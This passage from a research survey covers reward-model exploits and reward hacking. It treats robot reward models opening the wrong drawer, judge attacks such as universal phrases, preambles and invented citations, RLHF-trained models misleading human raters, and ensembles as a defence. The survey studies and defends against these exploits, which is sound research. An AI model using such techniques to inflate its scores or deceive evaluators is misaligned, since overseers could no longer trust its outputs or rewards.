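Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, look for such gaps before an agent is deployed. Their method, ReQueST, invents trajectories and asks a person to label them:

1. Let an agent act at random in the environment, and train a generative model on the results. This model learns which starting states are likely and how actions change the state.
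2. Use the generative model to create trajectories that would be informative to label.
3. Ask the person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model, which is an ensemble of four networks, and return to step 2 until the person is satisfied.
5. Deploy an agent that plans its actions using the learned reward and the learned dynamics.

In step 2, the search uses gradients to find the trajectory τ that maximises

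J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. J is one of four objectives. The first maximises the predicted reward to look for exploits, and the second minimises it to show what the reward model treats as dangerous. The third maximises disagreement within the ensemble, and the fourth maximises the difference from trajectories that already have labels.

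In one task, an agent had to move across a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, near the goal and far from the trap. A few demonstrations showed neutral states on the way to the goal and good states inside it, further up and to the right. The reward model wrongly predicted even higher rewards for states beyond the goal in the same direction. The first reward-maximising queries were therefore in the upper right corner, and labelling them neutral corrected the mistake.

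Reddy and colleagues then moved the agent's starting point to the upper right corner, so it had to get around the trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The two comparison methods collected labels only on trajectories an agent had carried out from the original starting point. Their reward models misclassified every unsafe state, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

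The setup gave ReQueST an advantage, because the researchers deliberately put the trap where the other methods would rarely go. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. The labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could label invented trajectories reliably.

It is also unclear how much the search for exploits contributed. In the navigation task, removing the reward-maximising queries did not reduce the reward model's accuracy, but removing the queries that targeted disagreement did. ReQueST also beat both comparison methods in a car-racing game, where the queries that minimised predicted reward mattered most because they showed the car leaving the road.

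### Impossible trajectories and real exploits

A high-scoring trajectory from a generative model may be physically impossible. The navigation queries are an extreme case because Reddy and colleagues set λ to zero. The agent could move at most 0.01 units per step, so it needed at least 141 steps to cross the square diagonally, but a query could cross it in one. The label was still useful because it depended only on the destination, which the agent could reach by normal movement.

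Impossible trajectories were less useful in the car-racing game, where each state was an image. The search often produced sequences that a person could not interpret, even when λ was high. It worked best when each query began with a real image and the learned dynamics determined everything that followed.

Researchers can tell whether a trajectory is impossible or a real exploit by carrying out its actions in the simulator or on the robot. If the high score disappears, the trajectory was probably an artefact of the generative model, although small errors in the predicted movement can also spoil an exploit that would otherwise work. If the score stays high and the true reward is low, training could reinforce the behaviour. An impossible trajectory can still mislead an agent that plans with the same generative model, as ReQueST's does, because the agent may choose actions for a predicted reward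 that it won't receive.

A policy produced the spinning arm and the misplaced spoon by acting in their simulators, so they raise no such doubt there. One recent study used a real robot to test whether an exploit also works outside the simulator.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Newer robot reward models are often vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They score how well a robot's attempt followed an instruction. *RoboReward* (2026) describes some simple mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a general vision-language model's scores earned more and more reward on a nut-assembly task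 without ever completing it.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran a more thorough test. Its main target was Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight frames of an attempt. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the model, reports that it detected failures better on average than the alternatives, with few false alarms.

The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a policy against each frozen reward model, with three to five runs per reward and 5,040 attempts per run. They used the simulator to check which drawer had opened. They then tested some of the policies on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 attempts per row of the table. In a wrong-drawer failure, the robot opened the upper drawer but not the middle one.

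| Reward used for training | Success, simulator (%) | Wrong drawer, simulator (%) | Success, robot (%) | Wrong drawer, robot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| True reward | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, corrected | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Training with Robometer made the policy better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement. In language models, by contrast, over-optimisation usually makes true quality fall eventually. The robot results are less precise but in the same direction. The 95 percent interval for the gap in wrong-drawer failures between Robometer and the true reward is about 4 to 25 points.

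A standard accuracy check would also have missed the problem. Given a random success and a random failure by the initial policy, Robometer scores the success higher 85 percent of the time. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, this falls to 54 percent, barely better than chance. Only about 17 percent of the failures were of this kind, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

Most failures other than the wrong-drawer ones made little progress and scored poorly. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. At the optimum of KL-penalised training, each attempt's probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is its score and β is the penalty weight, and then rescaled. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome, β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17 to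 about 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to about 23 percent. Wrong-drawer failures would become more common even though successes score slightly higher, because both would replace low-scoring failures.

This suggests a check that developers can make before training. They run the initial policy, label the outcomes, and compare the average score of a particular failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues tried this in nine studies, and in all nine it correctly predicted whether the failure would become more common. They made seven of the predictions before training. In three of the studies, a robot trained against the original Robometer had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy instead. Stacking the decoy rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts in the one arrangement where the check predicted an increase, and disappeared in the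 other two.

The check needs only 120 to 512 labelled attempts, but someone has to define the failure first. A rare, high-scoring exploit that nobody anticipated would fall under "other failures" and hardly affect their average score.

The corrected version of Robometer in the table removes the reward for moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't mention to its original position and renders the frames again, and Robometer scores the new frames. Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back did not help. The correction needs no labels but requires a simulator during training.

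### Changing the instruction

Another way to test these reward models is to keep the trajectory fixed and reword the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases. The models scored progress from 1 to 5, and the paper counts it as a contradiction when the same recording received a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another.

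With the paraphrases that differed most from the original, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 60.7 percent of recordings, GPT-5.1 on 30.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.4 percent. Claude's rate may be artificially low, because it was one of three models that screened the paraphrases, and Jeung and colleagues discarded any that it judged to have a different meaning. RoboReward-8B, which is trained to score robots, contradicted itself on 11.4 percent.

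These contradictions matter when the score decides which behaviour to reinforce. Jeung and colleagues had each model choose the best of 20 recordings. Random choices averaged a true score of 3.16, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.56. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices averaged 3.22, hardly better than random, while RoboReward-8B's averaged 3.96. However, the contradiction rate counts underrated successes as well as overrated failures, so it doesn't measure how many exploits a model has. RoboReward-8B was among the most consistent models in this test, but training against it still made robots open the wrong drawer more often.

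## How do we know that a highly scored output is bad?

Rerunning the reward model confirms that a response scores highly, but showing that the response is bad requires evidence from another source, and that evidence can also be wrong. Researchers can use a simulator to check whether a robot opened the right drawer, but most text has no equivalent check.

Suppose a reward model and a checker each rank 1,000 pairs of responses. The reward model gets 50 pairs wrong, the checker gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 140 pairs, with the reward model wrong on 45 and the checker wrong on 95. A researcher who trusted the checker would report all 140 as exploits, though about two-thirds would be the checker's mistakes, and would miss the five pairs that both got wrong. A search for disagreements has the same problem, because it finds the checker's errors along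 with the reward model's.

### Answers that a program can check

The most convincing evidence comes from tasks with an answer key. When Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on AIME problems using scores from process reward models, rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so there is little room to dispute whether one matches the key.

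Other answer checkers are less reliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automated checking. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject correct ones because of their notation or format. One audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5 percent were correct. If a reward model had scored all of those responses highly, more than a third of the apparent exploits would have been correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers wrongly reject more answers from stronger models.

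Tests of computer programs tend to make the opposite mistake and accept bad code, but stricter tests can also be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 15.3 percent of a model's programs passed the original tests for a set of short Python problems but failed the extended tests. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong.

An answer key also can't show that a solution reached the right answer through invalid steps. A process reward model should give such a solution a low score, so a high score is an exploit. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to find these solutions. Human experts agreed with 98.1 percent of its flags, but it found only 83.2 percent of the flawed solutions that the experts identified.

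### Outputs made bad on purpose

Researchers can avoid judging quality afterwards by creating outputs with a known fault. Tiwari and colleagues did this by pairing solutions with unrelated questions and by having GPT-4o insert false assumptions into the reasoning.

When the question no longer matched the solution, Skywork-7B's score typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen-7B's hardly changed. Tiwari and colleagues count this as a failure of the Qwen model, and a policy could indeed earn a high reward from it by solving a different problem. But the Qwen model is meant to find the first wrong step, and a sound solution to another problem may not contain one. The experiment may therefore have tested the model on a task it wasn't trained to do.

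The false assumptions gave more mixed results. Qwen's score often dropped by the full 1.0, but it barely changed for many other solutions. A false assumption is also less certain to make a solution bad, because it does little damage if no later step relies on it.

Pathmanathan and Huang's flipped-preference policy is likely but not certain to write bad responses, so its outputs still need checking. The researchers suggest that another round of human labelling would make the examples more reliable.

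### A larger reward model as the standard

A gold reward model can grade any response, and it needs little enough compute to do so throughout a training run. The usual argument for trusting it is that it is much larger than the reward models under study. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and argues that it can stand in for human labellers for that reason.

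But a large model can have exploits too. The gold model in Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which they later found overrates long text with gibberish in the middle. The experiment is still valid because the gold model also labelled the training data, so its scores were the standard that the smaller reward models were supposed to learn. However, a response can be bad by human standards and still not count as an exploit.

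In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) are unusually open about how little their gold model can establish. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, using votes to decide which story was better. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79 percent of the time. People wrote all of these stories, so the figure does not directly measure the gold model's accuracy on stories from a policy trained against a reward model.

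One experiment used the gold model to compare judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict, as sources of reward. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human stories, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model also gives only a verdict and was trained by the same method as the verdict-only judges, and all of the models came from the Qwen3 family. The winning policies may therefore have written better stories, or they may have learned to exploit biases that the gold model shares with the judges that trained them. A small follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

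Gold models are also more consistent than people, which *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists as a limitation of its experiments. A gold model's labels are therefore easier for a reward model to learn than human choices are.

### What disagreement between reward models shows

If two reward models disagree about a response, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which one or whether the response is bad.

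In a synthetic experiment, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between the two reward models is a sign of low quality by measuring how it correlated with the gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses from the initial policy, so disagreement barely predicted their quality. It was −0.70 on responses from the Adv-RM attacker, so larger disagreements usually went with worse responses. The target reward model's scores were similar for both sets, so they don't explain the difference.

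This supports using disagreement to find exploits only when the disagreement is extreme. Small disagreements about ordinary responses are mostly noise, and Bukharin and colleagues conclude that penalising them during policy training could do more harm than good.

The −0.70 correlation may also be partly due to how disagreement was measured. The paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap between the two scores and the attacker's weighted difference, r₁ − λ · r₂. If the correlation uses the weighted difference and λ is large, it mostly measures how well the second reward model's score tracks the gold score. That would still be useful, but it would be weaker evidence about disagreement itself.

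### One attack, three judges

Bukharin and colleagues had no gold model for the three public reward models they attacked, so they asked people and two language models to compare the responses. Four annotators judged 50 samples from each attack method without knowing which method had produced them, and could rate two responses as about equally good. The language models judged attacks on 128 prompts, with each pair presented in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

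The table shows the percentage of Adv-RM's attacks that each judge considered successful.

| Target reward model | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The annotators, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B all agreed about the Skywork exploit, a response that only repeated the prompt. For the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the difference between the annotators and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 4 to 5 points, but the difference between the annotators and Llama 405B is far too large to be.

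Bukharin and colleagues' explanation is that the exploits also fool language-model judges, so these judges can greatly underestimate an attack's success. This is plausible here because the exploit was gibberish buried in a long response, and a judge could easily give it too little weight if the rest looked good. Llama 405B is also from the same model family as the target and might share its weakness.

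Llama 405B may instead have often been right, and the attacks less successful than the annotators thought. A long answer with some gibberish in the middle can still be more useful than a weak answer without any. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts are closer to the annotators', but they aren't strong evidence that the annotators were right, because DeepSeek-R1 also counted 27 percent of the synonym attacks on this model as successes, compared with 13 percent for the annotators and 1 percent for Llama 405B.

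The rule about order complicates both explanations. A judge that always chose the first response would give every attack a success rate of zero without ever consistently preferring an exploit. So the 24 percent doesn't mean that Llama 405B preferred the exploit the other 76 percent of the time, because some of those verdicts may have flipped with the order. The paper doesn't report how many did.

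The human figure is probably the most accurate, because people easily recognise gibberish. But anyone who quotes a success rate for this attack should name the judge, because the choice of judge changes the rate by a factor of more than three.

### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems

Asking more language models is an obvious remedy, but it works poorly if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this with pairs of responses for which they had trusted labels. They calculated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a panel of n judges:

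effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. For ten judges built from five open-weight models, ρ was 0.21, so the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their ρ was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

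Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and that having the same developer adds to the overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors when it compared language models with a different kind of automated judge.

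Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence helps only if the extra judges are accurate enough. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges from different companies.

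These figures come from fixed sets of responses. A probe or a training run changes the responses, and the judge may be less accurate on the new ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without a reference answer, rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's.

### Human raters miss errors too

Human judgement is usually the last resort for checking an output, and it often defines true quality. But a person may approve an answer after a few minutes that they would reject after an hour's work.

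In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. In one task, 35 raters read a model's argument for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers determined the right answers using untimed readers in the first task and an average of 34 tests per program in the second.

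The table shows how often raters approved wrong outputs before and after RLHF, on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF (%) | After RLHF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

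Each question had only two possible answers, so a rater who guessed would have approved half of the wrong ones. After RLHF, raters approved more than half of the models' wrong answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. Raters spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes.

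Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued that the training setup had caused much of the effect. According to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the policy was given such a short extract of each passage that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

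They repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full passage, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had not improved. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not the only cause of the original result. In a reply in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters can't check long articles either.

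The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It weakens the measurements of the raters less, because they had access to the passage regardless of what the models saw. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Even before RLHF, raters approved 41 to 47 percent of the wrong answers, so a person's approval after a few minutes of checking is weak evidence that a plausible answer is good.

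### Why obvious exploits dominate

Any reader can see within seconds that Zhang and colleagues' strings of programming terms don't tell a story about a girl and her dog. But a subtle error may take an expert an hour to find, and the confident wording that raises an output's score can also persuade the person checking it.

When raters miss persuasive errors, the reported exploits skew towards obvious faults. Suppose a search finds 100 pieces of gibberish and 100 persuasive wrong answers, all overrated. If raters catch all of the gibberish but only 35 percent of the wrong answers, as they did after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' first row, the study will report 135 exploits. Gibberish will make up 74 percent of these, although it was half of what the search found. Some methods add to this bias before anyone checks the results. Adv-RM, for instance, keeps only responses that a second reward model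 scores very low, which favours faults that are easy to detect. A good response mislabelled as bad can also do damage later if it enters the reward model's training data.

Building subtle faults into good responses makes it easier to know which outputs are bad. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight reward models on RewardHackBench, which pairs a good response with a version altered to exploit the reward model. On average, the models scored the good version higher in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-8B scored the good version higher only 40 percent of the time, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B only 21 percent.

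Averaging over all the alterations would have hidden this weakness. But removing "probably" from a sentence makes it worse only if the claim is uncertain, and someone who knows the subject has to judge that, even though the edit takes only a second.

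## Do exploits transfer between reward models, and do ensembles stop them?

An exploit transfers when it also works outside the setting where it was found, such as on new prompts, another dataset or another reward model. If exploits transfer between reward models, developers can search one model and use what they find to repair several. Developers can counter exploits that don't transfer by combining several reward models in an ensemble, so that the other models' scores outweigh the inflated one. The evidence suggests that many exploits work on only one model and that ensembles remove many of these. But similarly trained models also share some flaws, which ensembles don't remove.

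### New prompts and new datasets

Exploits often transfer across prompts. The phrase "Thought process:" fooled judges on thousands of questions. Tiwari and colleagues optimised a token string on eight flawed solutions, and it also raised one reward model's scores for eight other flawed solutions.

There is less evidence about transfer across datasets. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to write preambles, which are extra instructions for a second model that answers the user's question. The small model's reward was the score out of 10 that an LLM judge, Command R+, gave the answer. The answering model stayed the same, but the preambles steered it towards answers that the judge scored highly.

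Alazraki and colleagues trained on one set of questions and tested on another, MT-Bench, where the preambles raised the average score of the model Command R7B from 7.29 to 7.93. The answers don't seem to have improved. Experts who didn't know which answers came from the attack gave an average of 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them, and accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions fell from 45.9 to 44.2 percent. With 240 answers in each group, the ratings can't rule out a small improvement. Alazraki and colleagues think the judge gave higher scores for a tidier layout, with separate paragraphs and explanatory headers.

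On a third set of questions, Arena-Hard (scored from 0 to 100), the preambles added 3.5 points with Command R+ as the judge and 1.2 points with GPT-4. The exploit therefore still worked on a new dataset, but it was weaker when the judge changed too.

Training an attacker on one kind of exploit can also make it use another more often. When Beigi and colleagues trained an attacker only to cheat on programming tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 percent. This shows that the attacker's behavior changed, but it doesn't show that the same exploit works on more than one reward model.

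### Why two reward models might share an exploit

Two reward models may have the same base model, and so extrapolate similarly to unfamiliar text. They may have learned from the same comparisons, which leave the same gaps in both. Even if they learned from separate data, the labellers may have had the same habits, such as trusting confident answers.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured the effect of the base model. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest averaged 71.4 percent, with a standard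 deviation of 0.8 points.

The models differed much more when they were used to pick the best summary. When one of the largest models chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88 for the winner. Models with the same pretraining scored the winners 2.63 on average, confirming 89 percent of the apparent improvement, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35, confirming 76 percent. The unconfirmed part is error that the other models don't share. The confirmed part could be real quality or shared error, and these scores can't separate the two.

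### Conflicting results

Bukharin and colleagues tried the Adv-RM attacks on the other public reward models. They report weak transfer involving Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model and none between the two Nemotron models.

Part of this result follows from the method. The attack on the larger Nemotron model used the smaller one as its second model, so the attacker avoided outputs that fooled the smaller one. The attack on the smaller model is better evidence because its second model was not the larger Nemotron model, but it also searched only for outputs on which its two models disagreed. Adv-RM's results therefore show that many exploits are specific to one model, but they provide little evidence of how many are shared.

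The preambles had no such restriction. Alazraki and colleagues had three other judges grade Command R7B's answers and tested five older attacks. The perplexity filter in the table flags a response if a language model assigns too low a probability to any ten-token stretch. The threshold is set so that the filter flags at most 5 percent of ordinary responses.

| Attack | Missed by the filter (%) | Command R+ | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
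|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.29 | 7.58 | 6.40 | 9.02 |
| Lengthened answer | 91 | 7.31 | 7.36 | 5.61 | 8.74 |
| Claim that most people like the answer | 93 | 7.32 | 7.47 | 6.25 | 8.79 |
| Invented book citation | 88 | 7.40 | 7.48 | 5.92 | 8.92 |
| Answer followed by a polished version | 66 | 7.61 | 7.71 | 6.39 | 9.18 |
| Universal phrase | 4 | 7.41 | 7.33 | 6.06 | 8.94 |
| Preambles | 90 | 7.93 | 8.07 | 6.71 | 9.44 |

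The preambles raised every judge's score, by 0.64 points on Command R+ and by 0.31 to 0.49 on the judges they weren't trained on.

The universal phrase comes from *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, in which Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) searched, one word at a time, for a short phrase that would raise the score of any text it followed. The search used FlanT5-xl, a judge with 3 billion parameters. On a dataset of chat replies, four words raised this judge's average score for overall quality from 2.93 to 4.63 out of 5. When the same judge compared two texts instead, a phrase found specifically for comparisons raised the attacked text's chance of winning only from 50 to about 54 percent. The scoring result is more relevant to reward models because they also score each response separately.

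Raina and colleagues then tried the phrases from the scoring attack on Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. Phrases that targeted the continuity of chat replies inflated the scores from all three. Phrases that targeted overall quality transferred less well to the stronger judges, and results on news summaries were mixed. Shorter phrases worked better than longer ones on GPT-3.5, perhaps because the later words work only on the judge used in the search.

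The two papers' different results for GPT-3.5, whose scores fell in the table, may come from differences in their setups. Alazraki and colleagues used a phrase that targeted overall quality, the kind that had already transferred poorly to strong judges, and they also changed the questions and the grading instructions.

*JevAdvBench* (2026) tested transfer on a larger scale, though on decision models rather than reward models. Attacks found on one model, Jev, reversed 34.0 to 51.7 percent of the correct decisions of eight others, with no further search. Contextual attacks, which include supplying flawed reasoning, reversed 67.5 percent of decisions on Jev itself and 73.4 to 90.9 percent on five of the other models, while linguistic and structural attacks reversed less than 13 percent on each of the eight.

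Showing that exploits transfer requires more than showing that many models are vulnerable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks on LLM judges and found no model family robust to all of them. Zhang and colleagues produced high-scoring gibberish for two reward models, but trained a separate attacker for each. Neither result shows that text found by attacking one model would fool another.

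### Is readable text more likely to transfer?

One possible explanation is that only readable exploits transfer. Reward models learn from readable text, so they should behave more alike on it. The universal phrase and the preambles fit this pattern. The phrase lowered the scores from three of the four judges in the table, and the filter caught 96 percent of the responses containing it. The filter missed 90 percent of the preamble responses.

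The other attacks don't fit this explanation. Lengthened answers, claims of popularity and invented citations mostly got past the filter, yet all three lowered the scores from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because these attacks barely worked on Command R+ either and so had little effect to transfer. Adv-RM has better counterexamples, a repeated prompt and an answer without punctuation, which are both easy to read but each exploited a weakness of a particular reward model.

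Unreadable text can transfer too, as the universal phrases did on chat replies. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that nonsense strings that make one chatbot comply with harmful requests can also work on another, although they transferred better in one direction than the other.

Readability therefore explains at most some of the difference. The attacker's training objective seems to matter more. The preamble writer could use any feature that raised the judge's score, including a clear layout, which many judges probably reward. Adv-RM's attacker had to avoid features that its second reward model also rewarded. A fairer test would run both searches against the same reward models, then try all the resulting exploits on models that neither search had used.

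### Combining reward models

Early work on ensembles was optimistic. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, fine-tuned five reward models from the same pretrained network on the same data, changing only the random seed. A larger gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they reversed 25 percent of these to imitate disagreement among labellers. They combined the five scores in three ways:

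mean: the average of the scores

worst case: the lowest score

uncertainty-weighted: the average − λ · the variance of the scores

The table applies these rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.3 from every model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Exploit of one model | 4.0 from one, −0.5 from the rest | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
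| Exploit of all five | 2.0 from every model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean still ranks the single-model exploit above the good answer, because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules avoid this mistake. None of the rules helps when all five models overrate the response.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation when they combined the reward models' scores with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones.

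Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it on their own, but they needed a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance.

### Different pretraining helps, up to a point

Eisenstein and colleagues used their 25 reward models to compare ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose members also differed in pretraining. They first had to make the scores comparable, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each model's overall score level arbitrary, and the lowest of five scores might just come from the model with the lowest level. To do this, they added a small penalty during training that kept the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero.

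A larger reward model served as the measure of quality. When a single reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, the larger model scored that summary above one from the original policy 85.3 percent of the time. The rate was 87.3 percent with a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0 percent with a pretraining ensemble, both using the mean of their members' scores.

The gap was wider in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty. In one comparison, researchers used the smallest reward models to train a chat assistant and lowered the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger reward model's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 with a single reward model, from 1.50 to 0.04 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with a pretraining ensemble. Different pretraining made over-optimisation much milder but didn't prevent it. These scores may be too high, because the larger model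 was trained on the same preference data. Judgements by a separate language model showed more over-optimisation.

The policies' outputs show what the ensembles missed. The share of the assistant's answers containing lists rose to about half, although only about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data contained them. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, but when the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but summaries less useful. The missing numbers are a clearer failure than the lists, because a list isn't necessarily a worse answer.

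Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's members disagree most about responses near the boundary between good and bad. Far from the training data, they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement looks like confidence. The list result suggests that this shared error need not come directly from the labels, since labellers showed no preference for lists.

This also helps explain why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic. The gold model that labelled their training data also scored the results, so a bias that every ensemble member had learned from those labels didn't count as an error.

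### How a shared flaw defeats an ensemble

Suppose each of five reward models overrates 20 percent of bad responses. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same response in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent, of cases. Now suppose that one shared flaw accounts for 5 of those 20 points. All five then overrate about 5 percent of bad responses, roughly 160 times as many. With ten models, all ten would overrate about one bad response in ten million if their errors were independent, but still about 5 percent if they shared the flaw.

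Requiring all five models to agree is still useful because it removes three-quarters of each model's exploits, but these are the ones that differ between models. The shared flaw accounts for a quarter of any single model's exploits and more than 99 percent of those that fool all five.

A search makes this worse because it needs to succeed only once. Among 100 bad responses, the chance that at least one is overrated by all five models is about 3 percent if their errors are independent and over 99 percent if they have the shared flaw.

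### Cheaper ensembles

Most developers can't afford to pretrain five large models, so later work has mostly looked for cheaper ensembles. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several small scoring layers to one shared network and uses the lowest score. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other designs, including one that averages the weights of several reward models and one that gives each member its own small set of extra weights. It cites a comparison in which the extra weights worked better against reward hacking than separate scoring layers did. This result makes sense if diversity matters, because members that share almost the whole network probably share most of its exploits.

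Bukharin and colleagues compared ensembles with a single reward model retrained on the exploits that Adv-RM had found. They trained policies on real preference data with three different rewards: the mean of the ensemble's scores, that mean minus the ensemble's standard deviation, and the retrained model's score. Training was most stable with the retrained model.

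## How are discovered exploits used to retrain a reward model?

The retrained model in that comparison came from adversarial training, which adds discovered exploits to a reward model's training data with labels marking them as bad. Reward models learn from comparisons, so each exploit is paired with a better response. The result depends on which response is chosen, how many pairs are added and how accurate the labels are.

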